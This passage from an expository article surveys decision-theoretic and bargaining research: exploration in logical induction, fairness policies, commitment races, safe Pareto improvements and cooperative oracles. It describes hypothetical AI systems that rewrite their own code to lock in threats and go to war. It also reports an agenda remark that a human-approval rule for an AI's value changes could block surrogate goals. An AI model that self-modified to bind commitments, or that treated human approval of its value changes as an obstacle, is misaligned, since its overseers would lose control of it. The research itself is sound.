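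Demski held that an agent has only conditional probabilities of the kind that EDT uses, but that it can recover most of the outside view by going back to an early stage. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that one-boxes knows after n steps that the opaque box is full, so any sensible estimate of what it would get by taking both boxes is $1,001,000. At the earlier stage, after f(n) steps, the value conditional on a policy of two-boxing is $1,000, which matches what an outside observer would see a two-boxing agent receive. Each amount of thinking gives a different set of counterfactuals, and Demski did not regard any of them as the correct set. This fits his earlier claim that only one notion of counterfactual is available, but it makes an agent's success depend on when it applies that notion.

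### Exploring early over single actions

Stiennon tried a more modest combination of early and late beliefs. His agent explores over single actions at an early step k. At step n, it uses its latest beliefs to evaluate the action it expects to take, and its beliefs from step k to evaluate any action it has almost ruled out. This works in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent values one-boxing at about $1,000,000 using its latest beliefs and two-boxing at about $1,000 using its early ones, so it one-boxes.

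The early estimates leave out everything the agent has learned since. To show why this matters, Stiennon added a bonus of $1,000,000 for two-boxing whenever a statement X is true. X is built like the exploration sentence, but with a threshold of one half, so the predictor assigns it a probability of one half, and the agent, one step later, knows whether it is true. The best rule is to two-box when X is true and one-box otherwise. The predictor then assigns one-boxing a probability of one half, and the opaque box always holds $500,000. The rule yields $1,000,500 on average, slightly more than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing.

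Suppose the agent expects to follow this rule and finds that X is false. One-boxing is worth $500,000. For two-boxing, the agent uses its early estimate, from rounds where the predictor foresaw the experiment and left the opaque box empty. Those rounds always paid $1,000 and also paid the bonus half the time, for an average of $501,000. Two-boxing therefore looks better, and the agent breaks the rule. But the agent knows that no bonus is available when X is false, so two-boxing as a foreseen experiment would pay only $1,000.

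Stiennon's repair takes separate early estimates for when X is true and when it is false, and weights them by the agent's latest probability for X. This gives the correct $1,000. The method works directly only if X is unrelated to the action the agent explores, and Stiennon devised a more complicated construction for other cases. He later added a note that the article had major flaws. His theorem did not quite work as stated, and much of the method's success depended on choosing the right facts to include in X.

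Demski's algorithm can avoid this trap because it evaluates whole policies. After f(n) steps, the agent can see that the rule "two-box exactly when X is true" is worth $1,000,500 without knowing whether X is true, as long as that rule is on its list.

Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) raised a more general objection to early exploration. Ordinary exploration fails when predictors cannot tell that the agent is exploring. With early exploration, the later stages of the inductor predict which actions the agent will not take and again assign them probabilities close to zero, so conditioning on those actions is no more reliable than before.

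He designed a test problem with the same conflict. The agent receives an accurate prior and an observation that reveals whether it is about to explore and may also contain useful facts about the world. If the agent ignores the observation, it can find its counterfactuals by conditioning on the prior, and it does fairly well. If it updates on the observation instead, some actions have probability zero, and it no longer knows how to evaluate them. Policy selection never conditions on actions at the late stage, so it avoids these zero probabilities, but the agent must decide how to use the later information before seeing any of it.

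One reader of that post called exploration a hack. In a repeated problem, trying an inferior action can provide information for later rounds. In a single decision, exploration only makes the conditional probabilities well defined, and the reader thought an agent's ordinary uncertainty about what it will conclude should be enough for that. Stiennon agreed that exploration is a hack but was happy to rely on it for now.

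*Musings on Exploration* adds that estimates conditional on rare events are unreliable even when they are well defined. The agent computes such an estimate by dividing by the event's probability, so for an action it takes 1% of the time, small errors can grow a hundredfold. Some experiments also cannot be undone, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward close to the ground. Making the experiments predictable, or trying out whole policies, does not remove this danger. A commenter replied that an agent with a logical inductor learns mainly from the experiments of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate, so few agents would have to take a fatal step. The post's author answered that the agent would still explore forever.

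### When both players decide early

Demski was less sure what would happen when two policy-selecting agents met. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he thought they might end up near NicerBot without settling there. Two NicerBots always cooperate and get 1 each, but either could get 1.05 by cooperating only 95% of the time. He expected the result to change a lot if the agents used different functions f.

By 2019 Demski saw this as a basic weakness of updateless reasoning. Deciding first is an advantage against an opponent who observes and responds. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight wins against one who reacts sensibly. If both drivers are updateless, each tries to commit before finding out what the other will do. He called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Both would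 then have to choose complete policies, which is harder than choosing whether to swerve, with less time to think and without knowing the other's choice.

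## Two players with different ideas of fairness: bargaining without being exploited

The two drivers in Chicken agree that a crash would be terrible, but disagree about who should swerve. Many deals are similar in that both sides gain from agreeing but want different terms. Suppose Alice and Bob can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. If Alice insists on $60 because she thinks that is fair, and Bob insists on $50 for the same reason, they both get nothing. If Bob instead accepts any amount, anyone who knows this about him will offer him only $1.

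*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) separates this problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to achieve it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains that programs that can read each other's code can do this by each cooperating exactly when the other's code is identical to its own. Alice and Bob, however, want different agreements, and being able to make binding promises doesn't determine which one they should choose.

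### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for choosing among agreements. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. Call these two utilities d₁ and d₂. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than this, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

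which is the product of the two parties' gains from agreeing.

Suppose utility is money, and if the talks fail, Alice can take an outside offer of $20 while Bob gets nothing. If Alice gets a dollars, the product of their gains is (a − 20)(100 − a), which is highest at a = 60. Each then gains $40, for a product of 1,600, whereas an even split would give 30 × 50 = 1,500. Without Alice's outside offer, the formula gives each of them $50.

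Multiplying the gains avoids a problem with equal shares. Utilities have no natural unit, so we can double all of Bob's utilities without changing the preferences they represent, and "equal utility for both" has no fixed meaning. Doubling his utilities also doubles the product for every agreement, so the best agreement stays the same.

Other formulas have this property too, and they can give different answers. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Suppose neither party has an outside offer, but a rule prevents Bob from keeping more than $50. The Nash solution is still $50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Alice gets $66.67 and Bob gets $33.33, because she could have hoped for $100 and he for only $50. If Alice follows Kalai and Smorodinsky while Bob follows Nash, they claim $116.67 between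 them.

### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, Alice proposes a split of $100 and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. Bob thinks 50/50 is fair, but Alice thinks 60/40 is fair, so she offers him $40.

Bob does not have to choose between always accepting such offers and always rejecting them. He can reject an offer of x dollars, when x is below 50, with probability

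(50 − x) / (100 − x)

Bob rejects an offer of $40 with probability 10/60, or one time in six. Alice then expects 5/6 × $60 = $50, and Bob expects 5/6 × $40 = $33.33. An even split would also have given Alice $50, so she gains nothing by claiming more. The same is true of any unfair offer of x dollars, because Alice keeps 100 − x if Bob accepts, and he accepts with probability 50/(100 − x), so she expects $50.

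If Alice expects $50 from every offer, she has no positive reason to be fair. Bob can give her one by rejecting unfair offers slightly more often, say 1.1 times as often.

| Offer to Bob | Probability that Bob rejects | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice expects if Bob rejects 1.1 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | 1/6 | $50 | $33.33 | $49 |
| $30 | 2/7 | $50 | $21.43 | $48 |
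| $20 | 3/8 | $50 | $12.50 | $47 |

If Alice sincerely believes a 60/40 split is fair and will not change her offer, Bob averages $33.33 under this policy, when he could have had $40 by always accepting. But he does better than if he rejected every unfair offer, and nobody profits by making him a low offer.

The principle behind Bob's policy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky imagined two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each program therefore totals 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one program offers to cooperate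 in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first program 14 and the second 9. The second program would get 1 more by accepting than it would from mutual defection, but then every program that could read its code would offer it only this deal.

Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. This allows a compromise between players who sincerely disagree. Suppose the other program thinks (11, 13) is fair. Agreeing to that would reward others for self-serving ideas of fairness. The agent can safely agree to (10, 11), because the other program then gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting the agent's idea of fairness. The other program can reason the same way, since the agent gets 10 instead of the 11 it would have had under (11, 13). Both do better than the 8 they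 would get without a deal.

Each player can look for such a compromise by listing steps down from its own fair point, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with each step worse for both players. The two lists will usually meet unless one player's idea of fairness is extreme.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player exactly what the other considers its fair share. In the example this gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But the other program then gets 12 however little it thinks the agent deserves, so it could declare (9, 14) fair and cut the agent's payoff to 9 without reducing its own. One reader pointed out that some agents might do this out of mild spite, or because they break ties in whichever way hurts others most. Even a very small penalty would deter them.

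Yudkowsky noted in his reply that the size of the penalty should depend on who else is playing. In the ultimatum game, suppose one Bob in ten accepts $40 without complaint, and the others reject it 1.1 times as often as the formula requires. By offering $40, Alice expects 0.9 × $49 + 0.1 × $60 = $50.10, so the low offer again earns her more than an even split. To prevent this, the stricter Bobs would have to reject it more than 1.11 times as often as the formula requires.

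### Fair sets

In *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), Scott Garrabrant extends the idea to games with any number of players. Each player has a finite number of actions and chooses a mixed strategy over them. An outcome r is a list of everyone's mixed strategies, and each player's utility varies continuously with r. Player i has a fair set Fᵢ, the set of outcomes in which it does not regard itself as exploited. "Fair" is a loose term here, because a player may be happy to exploit others.

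Not every set of outcomes can be a fair set. Player i must have a response rule fᵢ, which assigns to each outcome r a set of strategies that player i would accept for itself. The fair set then contains exactly the outcomes in which the player's own strategy is already one of these. In symbols, r is in Fᵢ when rᵢ is in fᵢ(r). The rule has to meet three conditions:

- fᵢ(r) is never empty.
- fᵢ(r) is convex, so any mixture of two acceptable strategies is also acceptable.
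- fᵢ has a closed graph. If a sequence of outcomes, each paired with an acceptable response, approaches a limit, the response in the limit is acceptable too.

These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some outcome r belongs to f(r). They also mean that, whatever the others do, a player must have some strategy that avoids exploitation. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2q − p and 2p − q, a player cannot require a payoff of at least 1 for an outcome to count as fair, because it can get at most 0 against a player that always defects.

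The bargaining procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set. If several qualify, it can pick any of them.

To prove that such an outcome exists, Garrabrant combines the players' response rules into a single rule f, which responds to r with every combination of acceptable strategies. This rule also meets Kakutani's conditions, so it has a fixed point. Its fixed points are exactly the outcomes in F, the intersection of the fair sets, so F is nonempty. F is also compact, so any continuous function on it reaches a maximum.

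Now we keep only the outcomes in F that are best for player 1, then among those only the ones that are best for player 2, and so on through all the players. At least one outcome r remains. Suppose another outcome in F were at least as good as r for everyone. It could not be better for player 1, because r is among the best for player 1. Since the two outcomes tie for player 1, the other could not be better for player 2 either, and so on through the remaining players. So r is Pareto optimal in F. This order favors player 1, but we use it only to prove that an optimum exists, and the procedure itself can pick a different one.

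Garrabrant works through three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. In the simplest, each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 1's utility, 2q − p, exceeds player 2's, 2p − q, by 3(q − p), so player 1's fair set is p ≤ q and player 2's is q ≤ p. Each player can use the smaller of p and q as a response rule. The fair sets overlap where p = q, and each player then gets p. Of these points, only p = q = 1 is Pareto optimal, so both players always cooperate.

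This improves on NicerBot, which let an opponent get 1.05 by cooperating only 95% of the time. A player that insists on p ≤ q cooperates with that opponent at most 95% of the time, so the opponent gets at most 0.95. But matching without NicerBot's extra margin works only because the procedure picks the best outcome where p = q.

In the next example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Player 1 therefore wants 1.1 for itself and 0.8 for player 2. To encourage player 2 to agree, it requires that for every unit by which its own utility falls short of 1.1, player 2's must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8:

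0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1 · (1.1 − U₁)

Substituting U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q gives

0.8 − 2p + q ≥ 0.11 − 0.2q + 0.1p

which simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. Player 2's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. Together they enclose a kite-shaped region, with its top corner where p = q. There 70p = 40p + 23, so p = 23/30, or about 0.767, and each player gets about 0.767. The utilities are linear, so their maximums lie at corners of the kite, and this corner is the best one for both players.

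Because each player claims 0.1 more than an equal share, both lose about 0.233. A player who makes this claim against someone content with equal shares does no better. The conditions are then p ≤ (40q + 23)/70 and q ≤ p, and their best point is again p = q = 23/30, so the greedy player gets about 0.767 when it could have had 1.

Garrabrant notes that other numbers might not give a valid fair set. If player 1 demanded 1.5 for itself and 0 for player 2, with the same penalty, its upper limit on p against a constant defector would be about −0.07. A probability can't be negative, so player 1 would have no acceptable response.

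In Garrabrant's last example, player 1 again insists on p ≤ q, while player 2 always cooperates and considers any outcome fair if it does so. The fair sets then overlap wherever q = 1. Player 1 gets 2 − p and player 2 gets 2p − 1, so any change in p helps one and hurts the other. Every outcome from (1, 1) to (2, −1) is therefore Pareto optimal, and the procedure does not determine which one they get. A reader suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to these outcomes. The reply was that players could originally rule out outcomes by their own choice of action, but they can't once the choice is restricted to the Pareto optimal ones.

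The procedure also needs a way to pick the outcome and coordinate the players on it. Garrabrant had in mind players with access to something like a reflective oracle, a device that correctly answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that use the device themselves.

### Judging outcomes instead of counterfactuals

The agents that knew their own strategy defected because each considered what it would get if it acted differently. A player with a fair set does not need to consider this, because it judges complete outcomes, including what everyone does, and decides which of its own strategies are acceptable responses to the others'.

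Under the usual response rule, fᵢ(r) contains the strategies that give player i the highest expected utility while everyone else's strategies stay as they are in r. This rule also meets Kakutani's conditions. The outcomes in F are then the Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so the procedure can't pick anything better. If the players instead refuse only to cooperate more than the other does, full cooperation remains available.

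But someone still has to choose the response rule, and choosing well requires comparing how different rules would do. Yudkowsky makes such a comparison when he warns that an agent willing to accept (9, 14) will get no better offers. An updateless agent can compare bargaining policies and choose one before it learns what the other side demands. Bargaining therefore replaces a counterfactual about a single action with a comparison of policies, and depends on updateless reasoning or a designer to make that comparison well.

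### Whose idea of fairness?

Neither Yudkowsky nor Garrabrant says which outcome is fair. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" fair point and asked how to bargain given that point. He hoped that a good method would reveal what properties the point must have. Standard game theory does not supply the answer either. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the "folk theorems" for repeated games allow a vast number of equilibria, so a player still has to work out which one to play.

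DiGiovanni doubts that this policy solves bargaining, even if everyone who wants a fair deal agrees on what is fair. The policy is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. It prevents conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its demand as the best response to it. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to be confident of either condition. The policy's user decided not to adapt to the other side's demands because adapting would invite exploitation, and the other side may have committed to a large demand for the same reason.

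DiGiovanni argues that one capable agent's choice to be fair doesn't guarantee that others will choose the same, because agents with the same ideal decision theory can still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. They may also have learned from different opponents, and what works best in bargaining depends on whom one meets. He expects extreme demands to be uncommon, because symmetrical demands are acceptable to more agents and carry less risk, but he doesn't think we can be confident that conflict will never happen.

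### Racing to commit

In bargaining, as in Chicken, committing first can be an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo named the resulting problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning, perhaps just by thinking, what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time.

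Two agents can also make commitments before they know about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war. If they were dividing the $100 of which Bob could keep at most half, each would sincerely believe it was resisting an unreasonable demand.

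One objection is that a capable system would see this disaster coming. Kokotajlo replied that agents as a group would benefit from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit before it has thought enough. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that a program can bind itself by changing its code, can convince others that it has done so more easily than a person can, and may have less reason to care about its reputation. He held these views tentatively and was not certain that the problem would be important.

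Demski had already noted that updateless agents would also race to make commitments. DiGiovanni agrees, but grants that updateless reasoning can prevent some foolish commitments, because an agent that failed to consider a reasonable compromise can later do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted.

The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare, meaning they go straight. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. For a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability s, daring is worth 5s − 9(1 − s) and swerving is worth 3s + (1 − s), so daring is better when s is above 5/6. If both drivers start out 90% sure that the other will swerve, both dare and crash. Each has chosen the best policy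 by its own prior, and nothing guarantees that their priors agree.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that the race is avoidable because an agent can resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Days later its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and the remaining claim was that the method could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

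### Making failure less costly without settling the dispute

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair, or even on what would have happened without the change.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving always gives that driver more. But conceding produces a total of 8, and ordinary Chicken never produces more than 6, so both drivers could gain if the second conceded and they shared the total.

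They agree to play a "token game" in which each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve". A binding agreement then determines what they really do and who pays whom:

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

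If only the first driver writes "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise swerve.

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better, so daring still requires more than 5/6 confidence that the other driver will swerve. The drivers should therefore play the token game as they would have played the original. No result is worse for either driver than in the original game, and a crash is much less bad. Even if both are sure of winning, neither loses anything by agreeing. Two such drivers would not agree to toss a coin for who swerves, because each expects 5 without the toss and only 3 with it.

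The guarantee holds only if people play games with the same structure in the same way and there is some unused gain to share. In ordinary Chicken, without the extra option, side payments cannot produce a safe Pareto improvement, because every outcome except a crash already has a total of 6. For this case, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both drivers write "dare". If both do, they avoid the real crash and pay the outsider the 24 units this saves, so each still loses 9. If the outsider expects each driver to dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the drivers split the price in advance.

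Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments in token games made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make the players disagree more about which improvement to adopt. The original bargaining problem can therefore return when they choose an improvement, though with less at stake, because they can still fall back on the original game.

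In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether each player would choose to take part without a prior agreement. In one example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each may hold out for its favorite because it expects the other to give in.

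Their solution is a program that renegotiates. It first works out what would happen if both players followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, the players switch to it. Here they could switch to the third slot and get 1 each. Each player still makes its original demand, so it keeps its chance of getting 3 if the other gives in.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1. In a dispute over territory, the guarantee means that neither side ends up worse off than if it had given the other all the territory. Renegotiation cannot guarantee more, because a player may be so confident of getting its favorite outcome that it refuses any fallback that would rule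 that outcome out.

The result assumes that players commit simultaneously, that everyone can verify the commitments, and that players do not expect others to punish them for offering to renegotiate. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), a summary of the work, first called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but a July 2026 revision described them as arguably strong. One version of the program offers the fallback unconditionally, which could encourage an opponent to bargain harder.

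### The 2026 research agenda

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, published an agenda for using safe Pareto improvements to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. In one of its examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the talks fail, both try to take control without the device, which is still a conflict but a much less destructive one.

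An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. If it is as likely to give in to threats against the new goal as to threats against the original, an opponent has no reason to threaten anything the AI's creators value. If a threat then fails and the opponent carries it out anyway, it does less damage.

Making failed bargaining less harmful might tempt either side to demand more. Each side will therefore want the other to demand what it would have demanded if they had not both joined the scheme. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this participation independence. It also considers a stricter condition, that an agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other would not join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance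 that the other would not, meets only the weaker condition. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter one is necessary.

Both conditions depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so this approach still relies on counterfactuals, though in another form. DiGiovanni had raised the same difficulty for Yudkowsky's step-by-step compromise, using the example of a friendly AI and an opponent called Clippy. Clippy may refuse to take part because it expects the friendly AI to demand more once a harmful conflict has been ruled out. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. This is possible in the 2024 model because players can check how a program responds to other programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether surrogate goals could work without such precise checks, since an opponent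 might only need to verify that the AI's goals had changed.

The agenda also includes testing whether current AI models recommend hasty commitments, and preparing to use AI for more of the research. Another concern is that people might rule out these methods by accident. For example, a developer might adopt the seemingly sensible safety rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

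## Choosing among equilibria: cooperative oracles

Two prisoners who each copy the other's probability of cooperating can settle on any shared probability p. Each then gets a payoff of p, so both prefer p = 1, but their rules don't favor it over any other value.

Garrabrant's bargaining procedure would pick p = 1, but something has to make this choice and coordinate the players on it. In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), the introduction to the same series of posts, Garrabrant proposed a device for this, developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It builds on an earlier device, the reflective oracle.

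### Reflective oracles

If the prisoners are programs that can read each other's code, the first might try to find q by running the second. But if the second does the same, each keeps running the other and neither finishes. No general method can predict every program's output either, because someone could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

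Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, got around both problems by using probabilities. Their programs can toss coins and can consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers a question in a single step. Each query names a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules for every program M that is sure to halt and return 0 or 1:

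- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule removes the paradox. Suppose a program L queries the oracle about whether L returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make x equal to 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. It can still give informative answers about L. For example, it always answers yes when asked whether L returns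 1 with probability greater than 0.4.

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Any candidate oracle determines how all the programs behave, and their behavior determines which answers are correct. The theorem guarantees that at least one candidate gives correct answers about the behavior it produces. There may be many such candidates, which brings back the prisoners' problem.

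Each prisoner can follow the copying rule by drawing a random number t between 0 and 1, asking the oracle whether the other cooperates with probability greater than t, and cooperating if the answer is yes. The answer is yes with probability q, the other prisoner's probability of cooperating. With one reflective oracle both prisoners always cooperate, with another both always defect, and with others both cooperate with some probability in between. All of these oracles answer every question correctly.

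### Why best responses lead to Nash equilibria

A conventional player would use the oracle to find its best action instead of copying. Suppose the player has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that simulates the game with the player's action set to each value in turn, while the other players' programs run as usual. If the resulting utilities are u(0) and u(1), E returns 1 with probability

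(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

On average this is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The player therefore asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if not. When the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random without lowering the player's expected utility.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let action 1 be cooperation, and rescale the payoffs −1, 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other does, so E returns 1 with probability 1/3. The oracle therefore answers no, and both players defect.

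When all the players in a game work this way, they play a Nash equilibrium, because each gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' actual probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved the converse, that every Nash equilibrium can be reached with some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, where each player should show heads half the time, their randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions about exact ties.

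A different oracle can't make these players cooperate, but it can help the copying prisoners because their programs are compatible with many outcomes. Garrabrant wanted to keep the honest answers and use Pareto optimality only to choose among the outcomes the programs allow.

### A jailer with no move

This plan has a problem because one oracle serves every possible program, and for each program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function.

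Suppose a jailer watches the two prisoners. He has no move, and his utility is the negative of the sum of theirs. If the prisoners go from cooperating half the time to always cooperating, each prisoner's utility rises from 1/2 to 1, and the jailer's falls from −1 to −2. The change hurts him, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The three utilities always add to zero, so any change that helps someone hurts someone else. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, including mutual defection.

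Garrabrant's solution uses the fact that the jailer depends on the prisoners while they don't depend on him. Player A depends on player B if B's action affects A's utility or what A considers fair. Dependence is transitive, and each player also counts as depending on itself.

A change from one outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a given player if it meets three conditions:

- That player is better off.
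- Nobody that the player depends on is worse off.
- Everybody who does not depend on the player keeps the same strategy.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if the outcomes the players' rules allow include no such improvement for any player.

For the first prisoner, going from p = q = 1/2 to p = q = 1 is a stratified improvement. Both prisoners gain, and the jailer's loss doesn't count because neither prisoner depends on him. Returning to mutual defection is not a stratified improvement for the jailer, because he depends on both prisoners and the change harms them. Only full cooperation is stratified Pareto optimal.

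All games use the same oracle, so without the third condition, switching to an oracle that is better for one game might count as an improvement even if it changed how other players played an unrelated game.

With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists, and one can find it in layers. One first takes a group of players who depend only on one another, chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal for them, and fixes their strategies. One then does the same for a group whose members depend only on one another and on players whose strategies are already fixed, and continues until no players are left. In the example, the prisoners come first and the jailer comes last, with nothing left to decide.

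### An endless chain of players

The layered method needs a first layer, which an infinite game may not have. One example is a game with a player for every integer. Each player chooses a probability of saying yes, and its utility equals that probability. Each player's own rule requires its probability to be exactly half that of the player before it, but allows any probability if the player before it never says yes.

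Either no player ever says yes, or there is a first player who says yes with positive probability, and the probability halves with each player after that. There must be a first such player because the probabilities double with each step backward and would eventually exceed 1.

None of these outcomes is stratified Pareto optimal. Suppose player 5 is the first to say yes, with probability 1, followed by player 6 with probability 1/2 and player 7 with probability 1/4. Player 4, who now gets nothing, would gain by saying yes with probability 1. That would cut player 5's utility from 1 to 1/2, but player 4 does not depend on player 5, and nothing changes for the earlier players. The change is therefore a stratified improvement for player 4. Player 3 could then do the same to player 4, and so on without end. If nobody says yes, any player could make the first such improvement.

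The remedy is to accept an outcome that is only almost stratified Pareto optimal for each player, meaning that outcomes fully optimal for that player come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose that player −n is the first to say yes, with probability 1. Player 0 then says yes with probability 1/2ⁿ and can't improve on this, because the player before it determines its choice. As n grows, every player's probability shrinks toward zero. The outcome in which nobody says yes is therefore almost optimal for every player, and no other outcome is.

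It looks like a poor choice, since everybody gets nothing. The argument for allowing it is that players in this framework can respond to one another only continuously, so a possible improvement should rule out an outcome only if the improvement survives small changes to that outcome. For any one player, a tiny change here is enough to reach an outcome that is fully optimal for that player, but no tiny change reaches an outcome that is fully optimal for everybody.

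### The existence theorems

These definitions carry over to programs that use a reflective oracle. One program depends on another if it asks the oracle about the other's output to choose its action or calculate its utility. A weak cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player. A strong cooperative oracle is also fully stratified Pareto optimal for players in well-founded groups. A group is well-founded if it is finite and its members depend only on one another and on other well-founded groups. The prisoners form a well-founded group, but the endless chain contains none.

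A 2018 theorem states that a strong cooperative oracle exists. The proof starts with a finite list of players and works through them in layers, as before, but keeps all the optimal reflective oracles at each layer instead of choosing one. This leaves a nonempty set of oracles that are stratified Pareto optimal for everyone on the list. The proof then adds the set's limit points to make it compact, which is why the word "almost" is needed.

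Any finite number of lists can be merged into one longer list, so any finite number of these compact sets share an oracle. By compactness, all of the sets then share an oracle, which is almost optimal for every player. The proof of the strong version starts with only those oracles that are already fully optimal for the well-founded groups.

A second theorem links these oracles to ordinary games with finitely many players and actions. The players' programs must always halt and ask the oracle only about one another, and each player's action probabilities must change continuously with the other players' probabilities. For each outcome consistent with all the programs, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If the outcome is also Pareto optimal among the consistent outcomes, some strong cooperative oracle leads them to it. For the copying prisoners, this means cooperating with probability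 1, with or without a jailer.

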